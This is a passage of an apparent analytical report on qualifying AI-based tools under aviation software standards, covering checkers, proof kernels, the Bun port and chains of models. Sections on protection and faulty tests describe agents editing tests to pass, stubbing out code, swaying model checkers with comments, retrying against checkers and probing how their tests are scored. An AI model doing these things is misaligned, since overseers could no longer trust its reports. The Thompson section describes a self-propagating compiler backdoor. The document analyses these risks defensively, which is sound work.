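- **Input:** one practice problem in English, of at most 500 words, with the five exam problems that an ordinary search program ranks as most similar.
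- **Output:** "match" or "no match". Any other answer stops the run.
- **Accuracy:** the search program and the model together miss no more than 1% of reworded exam problems.
- **Environment:** a fixed copy of the weights, with fixed instructions, settings and supporting software.
- **Limits:** the model doesn't judge whether a problem makes sense or has a correct solution. An engineer reads any problem that is too long or in another language.

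The last item follows the FAA's 2003 order, which suggested that the requirements for a verification tool include an analysis of what the tool will not do and how the company will make up for it. The accuracy item is less conventional because it allows some misses, whereas an ordinary code checker would be required to find every violation of a rule. However, the engineer whom the model would replace also misses some violations.

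People from another organisation should run the test. Once the developer has frozen the model, they collect 300 reworded exam problems that neither the developer nor the model has seen, and mix them with ordinary practice problems so that the test looks like normal work. If the checker finds all 300, the rule of three puts its miss rate at no more than 1%. The testers give the same material to the engineers who have been doing the job. If the engineers find 285, or 95%, the developer has good evidence that the checker is at least as good as they are. The testers also count how many ordinary problems the checker flags by mistake, since an engineer has to look at each of those.

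This test would answer some of Charrier's objections. Besides determinism, he asks how the developer trained the AI, whether anyone can estimate its rates of false positives and false negatives, and whether anyone can explain its decisions. The test measures both error rates. TQL-5 doesn't require a developer to show how a conventional tool was developed or why it reached a particular result, so it would be odd to refuse an AI checker on those grounds alone. The developer can make the output repeatable, and the FAA's earlier interpretation would also have allowed harmless variation in a checker's output.

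An authority could reply that TQL-5 is so light because the committee had conventional tools in mind. When a conventional checker finds one violation of a rule, engineers can usually expect it to find similar ones. A language model might find 300 reworded problems and miss a kind of rewording that no tester thought of. The user's check of known defects would also be less useful for a model whose faults nobody can trace to a cause. These are good reasons for a larger and more varied test than TQL-5 normally involves, but they don't seem to rule out qualification for such a narrow job.

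If the authority accepted the evidence, the developer could stop having an engineer check the practice problems for reworded exam problems, but only on that project, with that copy of the model and that kind of problem. The developer couldn't use the same model to judge the solutions. It also couldn't cite the model's results as a reason to drop other checks, because criterion 2 would then apply. Even if the model did well at checking, the developer couldn't let it write the script.

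The developer also couldn't claim that the practice set was free of exam problems. If the script leaves 50 reworded problems behind and the checker has a 1% chance of missing each, the chance that at least one remains is about 39%. With an engineer who has a 5% chance of missing each, it is about 92%. The checker would be a clear improvement on the engineer, but the developer would still need to treat the exam results with some caution.

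## What safety regulators and standards bodies require of AI-based tools

No aviation regulator seems to have finished a rule on qualifying AI-based tools, so a company with a narrow checker would have to negotiate with its authority. The clearest public guide to what a regulator would want is a paragraph in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

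EASA addresses "AI-based tools used by approved organisations", which in Europe include companies that design, build and maintain aircraft. It says each area of aviation should apply a risk-based filter to decide whether a tool needs qualification. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk.

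This is close to the test in Section 12.2 of DO-178C, with a few differences.

| | DO-178C, Section 12.2 | EASA's 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Work the tool takes over | A process the standard requires | A safety-related activity |
| When the tool is exempt | Someone verifies its output | Someone verifies its output "fully and independently", and even then it only "may" be exempt |
| How strict qualification is | Five levels, set by a table | In proportion to the risk, with no scale |
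| Who it concerns | Companies seeking approval for aircraft software | Any organisation with an aviation approval |

The first difference makes EASA's version easier to use outside aircraft software. EASA mentions tools that help people decide which safety information to look at first. Suppose a maintenance company has a language model rank 500 defect reports by urgency, and an engineer reads only the top 50. No DO-178C objective covers this work, but it is safety-related and nobody verifies how the model ranked the other 450 reports. Under EASA's test, the company should qualify the model. An AI developer could apply the same test without a complete list of required checks, but someone would still have to decide which activities are safety-related.

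The paper has no legal force. EASA offers it as a contribution to international discussion and says it doesn't expect other authorities to copy one regulatory model unchanged. EASA asks the conference only to take note of its work and encourage further cooperation. The paragraph leaves out what evidence would qualify an AI-based tool, and whether "independently" means independent of the tool or of the person who used it. It does show that EASA currently wants to apply the usual principle to AI-based tools rather than ban them or exempt them.

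### EASA's rulemaking so far

EASA has been working towards AI rules under its AI Roadmap 2.0, published in May 2023. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, divides the current phase, from 2024 to 2027, into three strands: technical exploration, rulemaking and AI-based tools. The first two strands have produced long documents. For the third, the slides give only the heading "Trustworthy AI tools", and EASA's September list of recent publications includes nothing specifically about tools.

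EASA's rulemaking on AI has produced Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft published for comment. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA's summary doesn't mention tools.

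The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* appeared in September. EASA plans a second proposal that will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The filter in the September paper would fit naturally in that proposal, since the filter is also supposed to vary by area.

In the exploration strand, EASA has published a series of Concept Papers setting out what it expects to require. It released the proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the person overseeing an operation may be remote or absent. The announcement doesn't mention tools either. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper's opening chapters, reports that EASA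 leaves some room for off-the-shelf language models, under strict limits on how critical their function may be. Those limits concern AI that works as part of an aviation system, and don't cover whether a company may use a language model to write the system's code.

Concept Papers aren't binding, but in Issue 02 EASA said it might refer to the material in a Certification Review Item, a document in which the authority and the company settle a question that the existing rules don't cover. The papers' requirements for software tools that train models could therefore still affect a project.

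### The software that trains an aircraft's AI component

Suppose a company wants an aircraft's camera to recognise runways. Its engineers label thousands of photographs, and a training framework such as PyTorch adjusts the weights of a neural network until the network labels them correctly. The company then installs the weights on the aircraft, without the framework that produced them.

If nobody verified the weights, the framework would seem to fall under criterion 1. It would then need TQL-4 (38 objectives) for Level D software and TQL-3 (70 objectives) for Level C. The popular frameworks are large and change often, and their developers didn't write them with those objectives in mind.

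EASA avoids most of this work through an objective called LM-03. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that a company must identify its training environment, including the hardware and software libraries, but must qualify that environment only if the company claims certification credit for it. A company claims credit if it argues that its training process reliably produces a safe model. EASA prefers companies to rely on the training environment as little as possible and to concentrate on the finished model.

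The framework is then in much the same position as an unqualified compiler. Instead of qualifying it, the company has to check that the data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled. It has to test the model on separate data that reflect the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, and quantify how well the results should carry over to new inputs. It also has to show that the model performs no worse on the aircraft's computer than on the training computers.

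Under EASA's approach, testing the trained model can remove the need to qualify the framework, but only within narrow limits. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially refusing machine-learning components at Levels A and B, and attribute this to a lack of operating experience and of accepted methods for assuring such components. EASA will also accept only offline supervised learning, in which the model learns from labelled examples before entering service and doesn't change afterwards. If tests could verify a trained model as thoroughly as they verify a compiler's output, the limit on levels would be harder to justify.

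According to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, testing a model can support most of the objectives for verifying low-level requirements, if the company also shows that the test data are correct and complete. But testing doesn't solve the problems of traceability and coverage. If the company instead treated the weights as a parameter data item, DO-178C would require it to verify all the behaviour that results from them, which the paper describes as impossible for a large model.

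The tests also depend on the tools that prepare the data. Suppose a tool for removing faulty photographs discards every dark one, including all those taken at night. If the company uses the tool on both the training and the test photographs, the model never learns to recognise runways at night and is never tested on night-time photographs. If the model is right 99% of the time by day and 60% at night, and a tenth of landings are at night, the company would measure 99% accuracy in the test, while the true figure would be about 95% (0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60%). This is another common-cause error, and adding more test photographs filtered by the same tool wouldn't reveal it.

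DO-178C's criteria don't fit the photograph tool neatly, because its output shapes the model but isn't installed on the aircraft. In *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development*, Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues (2023) compared the tool classification in DO-330 and a related standard for aeronautical data with how engineers develop machine-learning systems. They proposed extending the criteria to cover tools that manage data and train models. They also suggested that qualifying tools could compensate for some known gaps in verifying the models themselves.

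EASA wants to rely on the tools as little as possible and put the effort into the model, while Dmitriev and colleagues would get some of the missing confidence from the tools. A company could combine the two approaches by leaving the training framework unqualified but qualifying the tool that selects its test data. Giving priority to the test-data tool seems better for an AI developer, because errors in the test data also weaken the evidence about every other tool.

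### An unfinished standard for machine learning

Kaakai also co-chairs the EUROCAE committee that is writing ED-324, the planned industry standard for aircraft systems with machine learning. SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle and aerospace industries, will publish the same text as ARP6983. In August 2025 the two bodies were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, so further delay wouldn't be surprising.

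*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the SAE International and EUROCAE committee's presentation to the FAA, describes the seventh draft. The first issue will cover only offline supervised learning, and companies won't be able to use it for software above Level C. The slides describe a "performance-based approach", with requirements for performance, data quality and the development process. They don't mention tool qualification, so they don't show whether the committee has taken up the 2023 proposal.

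Even a finished ED-324 would leave out much of what AI developers do, because they train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for the second issue. EUROCAE plans to publish a separate report in June 2027 on how far the standard falls short for reinforcement learning. Until then, aviation's guidance on training tools contains very little about graders.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

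The FAA doesn't seem to have published a position on qualifying AI-based tools. Its circular AC 20-115D still recognises DO-330 and makes no exception for AI. A company could therefore try to qualify an AI-based tool under DO-330 or propose another method.

For AI on the aircraft itself, the FAA settles new questions one project at a time. Bezzecchi and colleagues contrast this with EASA, which prefers to write general guidance first. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety asks companies to use existing processes unless these are clearly inadequate. If they are inadequate, the company and the FAA agree on a method for that project and record it in an issue paper.

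Collins Aerospace tried this with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed more computing power. The company chose a Level D function so that it and the FAA could work out the new kinds of evidence without much risk. Collins described the network, the conditions in which it would operate, the training data, the training tools and settings, and the test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can show compliance.

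That is a precedent for a trained component with one simple job, whose advice a pilot can ignore. A company could propose an AI-based tool in the same way, and the narrow checker would be a sensible first candidate. The FAA may already have discussed such a tool without outsiders knowing, since issue papers often contain confidential information. However, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on American research done between 2021 and 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify AI in aircraft.

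### Standards for cars and other industries

In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI safety for car makers. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard. It deals mainly with AI inside vehicles, but one clause covers how much confidence a company can place in the frameworks and software tools it uses to develop that AI. It supplements ISO 26262, whose confidence levels for conventional tools remain in use.

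The draft ISO/IEC 22440, on AI and functional safety, may be more directly useful. Functional safety concerns the parts of a machine that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as a sensor that stops a robot when someone comes too close. Among the documents he lists in slides for a June 2026 workshop, Charrier singles out the draft's Appendix C, on classifying and qualifying AI tools. An earlier ISO and IEC report, TR 5469 (2024), separated AI that performs a safety function from AI that engineers use only during development.

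Appendix C could give other industries a method before aviation has one. But the text is still a draft, and its effect will depend largely on whether the final appendix is normative, meaning companies must follow it to comply, or only informative.

### What engineers do in the meantime

Charrier presented his slides at a workshop run by ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical products. He advised keeping a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes, but he meant this to start a discussion, and the workshop didn't adopt it as a formal position. His advice meets EASA's test only if the person verifies the tool's output. In its September paper, EASA warns that for AI systems in general, placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

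Charrier suggests that AI could work out what existing code is for and write requirements for it. If the code contains a mistake, such as the miscount in the low-speed warning, the requirements would probably contain it too, and even a careful reviewer comparing the two could miss it because they would match.

*Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025), a presentation on software for spacecraft and aircraft, gives a similar example with tests. An engineer asks a language model to test a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The model writes a test that gets its expected answer by calling the same function. The test compares the function's answer with itself, so it passes even if the temperature is wrong.

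Seres recommends that companies keep a record of everything AI has generated and whether anyone has reviewed it. Otherwise, he says, they need to qualify the tool under DO-330, which is "currently not feasible for LLMs". His claim is probably right for a model that writes code nobody checks, but it seems too broad for a narrow checker at TQL-5. He also advises using separate models for specific tasks and verifying each for its own task, which would make TQL-5 easier to reach.

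His company, Astra Labs, sells software for this kind of work, so it benefits if customers let AI generate material and then track the reviews. He also claims that continuous automated checking saves enough to pay for the extra reviews, but the slides contain no cost figures.

An AI developer could keep these records with little effort, and the software company that He and colleagues studied already had similar ones. The developer could then use its records to list every AI-written change that nobody has read, and decide which of them are safety-related. Under EASA's test, it needs a qualified tool for the safety-related ones.

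## Leaving the code writer unqualified and qualifying the checker

A company doesn't have to qualify a code generator if a qualified tool verifies everything the generator produces. For Level A software, it then has to qualify a checker at the lightest level, TQL-5, instead of a generator at the strictest, TQL-1. This approach is attractive for AI because nobody can supply TQL-1 evidence for a coding agent. The company could let the agent write the code and focus on building a checker simple enough to qualify.

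DO-330 discusses this arrangement in an appendix, under FAQ D.7. Pothon lists the FAQ's four conditions and notes that the FAQs explain the guidance without adding to it.

- **Coverage:** the checker verifies every objective that applies to the writer's output. Where it can't, people or other qualified tools have to fill the gap.
- **Operating conditions:** the company configures the checker and sets it up correctly for the job.
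- **Common causes:** no single error affects both the writer and the checker.
- **Protection:** the writer can't interfere with the checker.

A company that meets all four still gets less credit than one with a qualified generator. According to Pothon, it can do less source code review but not less testing. It also can't replace a qualified checker with several unqualified ones, which he sums up as "n x 0 = 0 for any n". An AI developer would therefore get no credit for having three unqualified models approve a change, although Pothon accepts that extra tools may find more errors. This is his own reading, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software considered a paper on the subject but withdrew the proposal because opinions differed too much.

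### Covering every objective

DO-178C has six objectives for source code at the stricter levels, and Pothon goes through what a checker would have to do for each.

| Objective for the source code | What the checker must do |
|---|---|
| Complies with the low-level requirements | Detect wrong code and any undocumented function |
| Complies with the software architecture | Detect every departure from it, including in the flow of data and control |
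| Can be verified | Apply clearly defined rules about what makes code verifiable |
| Follows the coding standard | Check the standard's rules, with credit only for those it checks |
| Traces to the low-level requirements | Detect any requirement that has no code, while a person reviews the generator's log |
| Is accurate and consistent | Cover part of this, while other work covers running time, memory use and arithmetic |

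Companies have used this approach successfully for configuration files and databases, because they can define in advance exactly what each one should contain. Checking source code generated from a design model usually takes several tools and some manual review. The checker's requirements can be harder to write than the generator's, because they have to cover every way the generated code could be wrong.

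Pothon points out that comparing generated code with a second generator's version doesn't show that either version meets the requirements, even when the two agree. The same objection would apply if an AI developer had two agents write a script and accepted the result whenever they agreed.

For some of an agent's work, though, full coverage is easy. One example is the script that removes exam problems from the practice set, assuming for now that only exact copies matter. A short program can compare the script's output with the exam and the original practice set to confirm that no exam problem remains and that every other practice problem is still there. The second check is needed because a script that deleted the entire practice set would pass the first. If the output passes both checks, the developer has verified it completely, whatever wrote the script.

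The approach fails once the requirement covers reworded problems. No short program can decide whether one problem is a rewording of another, so the checker has to be a person or a model, both of which make mistakes.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker can verify much more complicated properties without any information about the writer. The writer states a property in a formal language and supplies a proof as a series of steps. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under a fixed set of rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

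Suppose an agent is proving that the counter in the low-speed warning never exceeds six. The counter starts at zero. Each new reading either resets it to zero or, if it is below six, adds one. So if the counter was at most six before a reading, it is at most six afterwards. Finding a proof for a large program can take great skill, but checking each step is mechanical. A careless or dishonest writer can make the kernel spend time checking false proofs, but the kernel will reject them unless it has a fault.

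The best-known program built this way is CompCert, a compiler for the C language. *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Xavier Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert and the machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program does. One stage of CompCert closely resembles the arrangement in FAQ D.7. A processor holds the values it is working on in a few registers, and the compiler has to decide which values go where. An unproved program generates an assignment, and a proved checker rejects it if it would overwrite a value that the compiled program still needs.

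Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with random C programs in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. They found some faults in the parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover, but in six years of processor time they found no case in which the proved part produced wrong code.

AI systems can now write both a program and a proof about it. Leonardo de Moura, who created the Lean proof system, described an example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing any compressed data returns the original. Readers can believe the theorem without trusting Claude, because Lean's kernel checked the proof. But the theorem alone doesn't show that the library is useful, since a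 program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

The FAQ's second condition is that the company must also set up the checker properly. Lean lets an author put a placeholder where part of a proof is missing, and gives only a warning. Authors can also add their own assumptions. A developer that relies on Lean therefore has to reject any proof that contains a placeholder or an assumption it hasn't approved.

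### Proofs of the wrong specification

*AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) gives an example of a complete proof that missed an error. A short C function adds two numbers and stores the total at a location chosen by the caller. An existing AI-based method wrote a formal specification for the function, and a conventional verifier proved that the function met it. But a caller may choose the location that already holds the second number. With 3 and 5, the function writes 3 over the 5, then adds 3 and 3, and returns 6 instead of 8. The specification should have required the total and the second number to be stored in separate locations.

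*AutoFraming* works out such conditions by analysing the code before a language model writes the rest of the specification. It got them right for 78 of 84 functions from real systems (92.9%). A specification derived from the code may also include the code's mistakes as intended behaviour, and Charrier's proposal to write requirements from existing code carries a similar risk.

Starting from written requirements avoids that problem, but the model may misread them. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) used models to turn requirements for nine Lockheed Martin systems, including an airspeed monitor, into properties that a verifier could check. Their method reached 46.5% verification accuracy, comparable to NASA's toolchain, with fewer false positives. They concluded that people still had to monitor the models, which sometimes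 misinterpreted the requirements. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models would probably score higher, but someone would still have to compare each property with what the engineers meant.

For a trained model, the difficulty is greater because nobody has a formal specification of good behaviour. A developer can specify that a training program reads every example once, or that a grader returns a number between 0 and 1, but can't write a formula that holds exactly when a model repairs programs the way its users want. Proofs could therefore cover much of the software that agents write for training, but not whether the resulting model behaves well.

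### The Bun port

Most software has no formal specification either. But when an agent translates a program from one language to another, the old version is a fairly good substitute, because it shows what the new one should do.

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, joined Anthropic when the company bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, and the final change added about a million lines. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

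No one could have read all of that in 11 days, so Sumner relied mainly on other checks:

- Bun's tests are in a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system there were 60,624 tests containing about 1.4 million individual checks. He merged the change after every test passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were really running.
- The Rust compiler rejects many memory errors that Zig allows. It reported about 16,000 errors of all kinds, which the agents fixed.
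- At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to look for faults.
- Sumner read many of the files alongside the originals, and he checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences.

The results were good by ordinary commercial standards. The new version fixes 128 bugs that Sumner's team can reproduce in the last Zig release. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on it since June, and Sumner says "barely anyone noticed". In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, while Bun's latest numbered release was still the Zig version.

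Sumner also lists 19 known regressions, things that worked until the port broke them, and his team has fixed them all. That is about one known regression for every 28,000 lines of the original, though there may be others that users haven't found.

Most of them came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, the Zig code made a call inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig runs the call in every build, but the Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, so the call disappeared too. The debug build worked correctly, so a test run only on that build could not have found the fault. The second condition of FAQ D.7 matters here too, since a company has to check the version it will use.

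In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. That cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the limit. The tests evidently didn't include a project that large.

The compiler also missed some faults. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. He had to tell the AI reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation. The compiler also gives less protection against memory errors inside blocks that programmers mark "unsafe", and Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe sites a week after the merge. *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026) reports that three days after the merge, the team had added Miri, a tool that looks for memory errors in such code, and fixed a serious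 one in the same change. Miri examines a program as it runs, and according to its documentation from Rust, it can prove that code is faulty but not that it is sound.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, raises a sharper objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), asking how a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code could be good enough for a million unreviewed lines of Rust. He had fallen out with Bun's team, and Sumner works for the company whose model did the port, so neither is a neutral judge. Kelley is right about hidden memory errors, which the same tests had missed for years. His argument is less persuasive about whether the new version behaves like the old one, because a test suite can be good at detecting changes even if it misses old faults. The 19 regressions show that this suite missed some changes too.

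The port wouldn't have met FAQ D.7, because the AI reviewers weren't qualified and the tests couldn't satisfy the separate objectives for source code. The port also depended on unusually good tests. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists an extremely robust test suite as one condition for repeating such a rewrite. An agent writing a new training program has no old version to match and no existing suite of 60,000 tests.

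### Errors that the writer and checker share

FAQ D.7 suggests two ways to avoid common-cause errors. Separate people can develop the two tools through separate processes, or the tools can use different technical approaches, as when someone solves an equation by one method and checks the answer by another. Pothon adds that the tools can't share components such as libraries, and that even two tools written in the same programming language may not be different enough.

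By that standard, a second copy of the same model is a poor choice of checker. Sumner's reviewers caught real faults, including code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice. Hiding the writer's reasoning from them probably helped, because its justifications couldn't influence their reviews. But they had the same weights as the writer, so they shared any gaps its training had left.

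Even when people develop programs separately, their errors may not be independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million test cases.

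The programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But in 1,255 of the cases, two or more programs failed together. Given the programs' individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced roughly 130 such cases. In two of the cases, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer keeps a limited number of digits. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

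Language models have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured this effect in more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. A checker from another company may therefore help less than a developer would expect.

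Suppose an agent makes 10,000 changes and 1% of them contain an error, so 100 are faulty. A checker that misses 5% of errors, whatever their kind, would let 5 faulty changes through. A checker that shares many of the agent's blind spots and misses 60% of its errors would let 60 through. The 60% is an assumption for this example and isn't the same quantity as in the study by Kim and colleagues. To get down to 5 with the second checker, the developer would need an agent that made one-twelfth as many errors.

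Adding a second checker widens the gap between a checker that misses 5% of 100 faults and one that misses 60%. If the second checker also misses 5%, independently of the first, the expected number of remaining faults falls from 5 to 0.25. If it misses the same faults as the checker that misses 60%, all 60 remain.

A developer may not know which kind of checker it has. A checker that misses 5% of planted errors may miss a much larger share of the agent's own. To measure that share, engineers have to find errors the agent made and count how many the checker missed. If 1% of the agent's changes contain errors, they would need to review about 3,000 changes to find 30. If the checker had passed 18 of those 30, its miss rate would be about 60%. This review is expensive, and the engineers will overlook some errors too, but a smaller or more artificial test could be wrong by a factor of twelve.

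A different kind of checker, such as a proof kernel or a program that compares two files, is often better where one exists, because it doesn't share a language model's misunderstandings. The people who write the specification may still share them, particularly if they ask the same model for help.

### Keeping the writer away from the checker

In DO-330, "protection" means whatever stops one tool from interfering with another. Pothon lists possible techniques, such as running the tools in separate parts of memory, running them at separate times, or disabling functions. If the standard requires independence for an objective, the tools need a higher degree of protection.

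These measures exist mainly to prevent accidents, such as a code generator overwriting the checker's files. A coding agent may edit the tests on purpose, because that can be the quickest way to make them pass. The developer should therefore keep the tests, the checker's settings and the results where the agent can't write to them, and run the checker from a copy the agent has never been able to change.

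An agent may also try to learn how the checker works. In August 2026, METR judged that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were mainly trying to understand how their test was scored.

An agent that can't tamper with the checker still has some ways to influence its verdict. If the checker is a language model, a code comment such as "the security team has approved this function" could sway it. A proof kernel ignores comments. The developer could remove comments before a model reviews the code, but the model would then lose any useful explanations as well.

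Repeated attempts are harder to prevent, because agents usually work by trying again until a check passes. Suppose the checker misses 5% of faulty versions and the agent submits 20 different faulty versions of a script. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20). A miss rate measured on single attempts would greatly understate this risk. The developer could limit the number of attempts, or run a second checker on the final version and never show the agent the results.

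Training the agent on the checker's verdicts has a similar effect, over many more attempts. The checker then acts as a grader, and training may favour the faults it misses. A developer that wants to rely on a checker should keep it out of the agent's training.

### Faulty tests

A check may also be wrong when nobody has interfered with it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair jobs from real open-source projects, and AI developers have used it widely to compare coding models. Tests that the models don't see decide whether each repair is correct.

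In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 jobs that its models had often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 jobs, had flawed tests that rejected correct repairs. Some tests required one particular way of writing the code, and others checked for functions that the job description hadn't mentioned. Those 82 jobs make up about 16% of the whole set, though OpenAI had picked the jobs where such flaws were most likely. Another OpenAI audit in 2026 found faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of the same kind.

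Tests can also accept bad repairs. *UTBoost* (Yu et al., 2025) added tests to SWE-bench tasks and found 345 repairs that the original tests had wrongly passed.

When a developer uses tests to verify an agent's code, a test that passes faulty code is worse than one that rejects correct code, because the first defeats the purpose of checking while the second mostly wastes time. During training, both kinds do harm. If a test requires a detail that the task description never mentioned, a model can pass only by guessing the detail or getting around the test, and training then rewards that behavior.

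## Tools that are used to build other tools

Aviation has a short rule for second-layer tools, which are used to build or test another tool that itself needs qualifying. A model that learned from faulty tests may become one by writing the tests for the next model.

Suppose a vendor is qualifying a code generator at TQL-1 and uses three programs of its own to make it. The first writes part of the generator's source code from a list of the symbols a diagram may contain. The second checks that source code against the vendor's coding rules, and the third is a compiler. While planning the work, the vendor has to decide whether any of them needs qualifying, and at what level. Pothon summarises the rule, which is in section 4.4.e of DO-330:

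- A tool that could insert an error into the tool being qualified takes that tool's level.
- A tool that could only miss an error takes TQL-5.

If nobody reviews the code that the first program writes, the vendor must qualify that program at TQL-1. The rule checker needs TQL-5. Testing the finished program removes the need to qualify the compiler, as it does for flight software.

Criterion 2 doesn't apply in the second layer, which lowers the level required for the imaginary AI developer's test-writing agent. Under DO-178C's criteria, the agent moved up to TQL-4 when its passing tests replaced the review of the script that removes exam problems. But the script is itself a tool, so under section 4.4.e the agent needs only TQL-5, however much other checking its results replace. An AI developer would do better to keep TQL-4, because dropping the review is just as risky when the script is classed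 as a tool.

DO-178B had no separate rule for tools that build other tools. It required a development tool to meet the same objectives as the flight software, including those in the section on tool qualification. The tools used to build that tool therefore fell under the same section, as did the tools used to build those, which Pothon calls the guidance's "recursiveness". Under DO-330, the strict qualification level can still pass from a tool that could insert errors to the tool that built it, if that one could insert errors too. The chain stops at a checking tool, because TQL-5 requires no evidence about how the checker was built.

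The other branches end where someone verifies a tool's output in full, or where a person did the work and other people reviewed it. These branches are usually short in aviation because companies have qualified few generators, and engineers write most of the generators' code by hand.

### Three generations of models

AI developers could have much longer chains of tools. Suppose a first model writes the training code and practice problems for a second, and grades the second model's attempts. The second does the same for a third, which is the code-repair model, again treated as Level A software. If nobody verifies this work, the second model could insert errors into the product, so it falls under criterion 1 and needs TQL-1. The first model could insert errors into a TQL-1 tool, so it needs TQL-1 too. The level doesn't fall with distance from the product, so the first model in a chain of ten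 would still need TQL-1.

| What people verify in full | Level for generation 1 | Level for generation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | TQL-1 | TQL-1 |
| Everything generation 1 supplies to generation 2 | Not qualified | TQL-1 |
| Only the code generation 2 supplies to generation 3 | TQL-1 | TQL-1 |
| Everything generation 2 supplies to generation 3 | Not qualified | Not qualified |

Since no language model can supply the evidence for TQL-1, a developer that followed the rule would have to verify everything at one of these handovers. The last one is the best choice, because once people have checked all the code, data and grades that go into the product, neither the model that made them nor any earlier model needs to be qualified. Checking an earlier handover removes that requirement only for the models before it.

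The third row matters most in practice, because code is the easiest output to review. A developer that reads all the code but only samples the practice problems and trusts the grader leaves two of the three routes open, so the chain is no shorter.

The chain of tools also has a weaker starting point than it does in aviation. The first model learned partly from text that people wrote on the web for other purposes, and nobody reviewed that text against a requirement for training data.

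### A change that no source code shows

Verification stops a flaw from passing from one tool to the next only if reviewers can see the flaw. In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that reviewers may not be able to see flaws passed on by a compiler.

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, then use the old version to compile the new one. Such a compiler can contain information that its source code lacks. In Thompson's harmless example, the symbol `\v` stands for the character with code 11. To introduce it, a programmer writes 11 into the compiler's source code and compiles it once. The new compiler can translate `\v`, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler gets it from the one before.

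Thompson then used the same method to hide an attack. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the resulting program would also accept a second password that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added another change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a compiler. He compiled this version once, installed it and deleted both changes from the source. Anyone who recompiled the clean source with the installed compiler would get another compromised compiler. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

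The vendor's tests of its code generator would probably miss a change like this, because the tests come from written requirements and no requirement covers the condition that triggers the hidden behaviour. The Level A search for untraceable machine code might expose it, but DO-330 doesn't require that search for tools.

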